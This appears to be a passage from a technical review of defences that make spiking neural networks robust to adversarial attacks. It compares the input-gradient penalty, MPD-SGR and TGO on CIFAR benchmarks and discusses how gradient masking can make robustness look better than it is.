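The penalty that Liu and colleagues actually use avoids this problem. Counting nonzero entries is impractical during training, so they penalise the sum of absolute entries instead, which is FGSM's predicted effect per unit of ε. Differentiating the sum directly made the SNNs untrainable, so they estimate it by taking a small step of size h along the gradient's sign and measuring the real change in the output:

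|f(x + h · sign(g)) − f(x)| / h

Here f is the probability of the correct class, calculated over only that class and the highest-scoring incorrect class. The defence mainly makes the gradient smaller, although it is described as sparsity regularisation.

The table gives accuracies for a WRN-16 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. An image counts as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every attack in the set of surrogates and RGA variants. Auto-PGD ran for ten iterations. Adversarial training used five-step PGD with ε = 2/255.

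| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 50 steps | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 93.89% | 5.23% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 90.97% | 33.49% | 14.62% | 9.13% |
| Gradient penalty | 86.57% | 34.79% | 11.70% | 8.25% |
| Both | 85.63% | 48.47% | 36.74% | 29.03% |

The penalty alone protected the network about as well as adversarial training did, but reduced clean accuracy much more. Combining the two worked far better than using either one. The combination lowered clean accuracy by 8 points on CIFAR-10 and by 14 points on CIFAR-100, from 74.59% to 60.37%. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 under Auto-PGD was 13.32%. On CIFAR10-DVS, clean accuracy fell by only about 3 points, from 78.8% to 75.6%. The VGG-11 tested there had 64.6% accuracy under FGSM and 61.2% under 50-step PGD, compared with 60.0% and 51.6% after adversarial training alone.

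These results are stronger evidence than a test with the training surrogate would be, because Liu and colleagues varied the attacker's gradient. They still overstate how robust the defence is, since Auto-PGD found many adversarial examples that 50 steps of PGD had missed. In the retests with the adaptive surrogate, another network trained with this penalty lost much of its apparent robustness, but the penalty still did best of the four training methods.

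Even the best result here does not suggest that SNNs have an advantage over conventional networks after adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' conventional network, with similar clean accuracy, kept 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD. It had a different architecture and was trained against larger perturbations, so the comparison is rough.

### Moving potentials away from the threshold

*MPD-SGR* reduces the share of neurons that pass on a gradient. It treats the membrane potentials in each channel as normally distributed, with a mean distance μ from the threshold and a standard deviation σ. For a triangular surrogate of width γ, the share is

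Ω = Φ((μ + γ)/σ) − Φ((μ − γ)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The defence adds the average of Ω over all layers, channels and time steps to the training loss, leaving out the output layer. For γ = 1 and σ = 0.5, moving the mean from 0.5 below the threshold to 1.5 below it reduces Ω from 84% to 16%.

The paper's main comparison gives the following accuracies, all without adversarial training. "Input-gradient penalty" is Liu and colleagues' method.

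| Dataset | Defence | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MPD-SGR | 91.63% | 47.59% | 20.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | Input-gradient penalty | 91.04% | 31.72% | 8.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | MPD-SGR | 70.42% | 34.51% | 9.03% |
| CIFAR-100 | Input-gradient penalty | 66.76% | 16.16% | 8.00% |

MPD-SGR was less accurate on clean images than the most accurate rival defence, by 0.86 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 points on CIFAR-100. With adversarial training, the CIFAR-10 network had 90.69% accuracy on clean images and 59.27% under FGSM. The large gain under FGSM on CIFAR-100 shrank to about 1 point under PGD, so part of that gain probably came from making a single gradient step less reliable.

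The paper also reports that the defence works with various surrogates and gradient approximations. This matters because a network can reduce Ω without becoming harder to fool. Suppose a neuron's potential is 0.2 below the threshold and a perturbation raises it by 0.25, which causes a spike. If training multiplies all distances from the threshold by five, the potential is 1.0 below, but the same perturbation now raises it by 1.25 and still causes a spike. With γ = 1, the surrogate has fallen from 0.8 to zero. Batch normalisation rescales and shifts each channel's input with learned factors, which makes such stretching easy, at least if we ignore the charge carried over between time steps.

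The most informative attack on this defence would therefore set the surrogate's width from the defended network's potentials, as the potential-dependent and adaptive surrogates do. Stretching the distances would then widen the surrogate by the same factor, without changing the gradient's direction.

Wang and colleagues (2026), who identified neurons near the threshold as the limit on an attack's potential strength, propose a related defence called TGO. During training, TGO moves membrane potentials away from the threshold, which they say makes the gradient sparser and so lowers the theoretical upper bound on the attack. It also adds noise to the neurons, so that each one spikes with a certain probability instead of switching abruptly at the threshold. They report that TGO significantly improves the robustness of directly trained SNNs in standard attack scenarios.

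The noise makes each neuron's response more gradual. Without it, raising a potential from 0.99 to 1.01 makes a silent neuron spike. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.2, the same change raises the chance of a spike only from 48% to 52%. But small changes in potential now also slightly affect neurons farther from the threshold, which would not respond to them in a deterministic network.

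TGO needs the same test with rescaled surrogates as MPD-SGR, because a greater distance from the threshold protects a neuron only if perturbations do not grow with that distance. If the neurons remain noisy at inference, the attacker must also average the gradient over many random draws of the noise, as with noise injection in conventional networks. Gains in standard scenarios alone would not rule out gradient masking.

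### What a sparse gradient can mean

Sparse gradients alone do not make an SNN robust, although several of these defences treat them as a cause of robustness. The exact input gradient of an ordinary SNN is zero almost everywhere, which is as sparse as possible, but PGD with a surrogate gradient still fools a direct-coded SNN on nearly every image.

The attacker's gradient for a pixel can be zero because the output does not respond to that pixel, or because the backward pass fails to capture the response. Max pooling over spikes can cause both. If two of the four neurons in a pooling window spike, removing either spike leaves the maximum at 1, so the network is insensitive to that change. If none of the four spikes, a new spike in any of them would raise the maximum to 1, but the usual software sends the gradient to only one of the four positions, so the attacker receives no information about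 the other three.

Changing the network, as Luu and Luu did, cannot distinguish these cases, because a network with average pooling learns different weights and responds differently to its input. A better test would keep max pooling in the forward pass and use the average-pooling gradient only in the backward pass. If accuracy under attack then fell sharply, the original gradient had kept the attack from finding adversarial examples. If accuracy stayed high with this and several other gradients, real insensitivity would be more likely.

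Tests that do not use the target's gradient can also separate the two explanations. Liu and colleagues added uniform random noise of up to 0.1 to every pixel of CIFAR-10 images. On these images, the normally trained WRN-16 had 67.5% accuracy, the network with the gradient penalty had 86.3%, and the one that combined the penalty with adversarial training had 81.9%. Masking alone could not have produced this gain, because the measurement does not use a surrogate gradient. The penalty must have made the network's actual output more stable, although robustness to random noise does not imply robustness to the worst perturbation.

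Tests with transferred examples gave similar evidence. On 50-step PGD examples made with another network, the WRN-16 trained with both the penalty and adversarial training kept 49.97% accuracy, compared with 41.55% for adversarial training alone and 30.40% for SNN-RAT. The advantage over adversarial training alone was 8 points in this test and 22 points in the white-box test. Transferred examples are weaker, so the two differences need not match, but the 8-point difference is less susceptible to errors in the target network's gradient.
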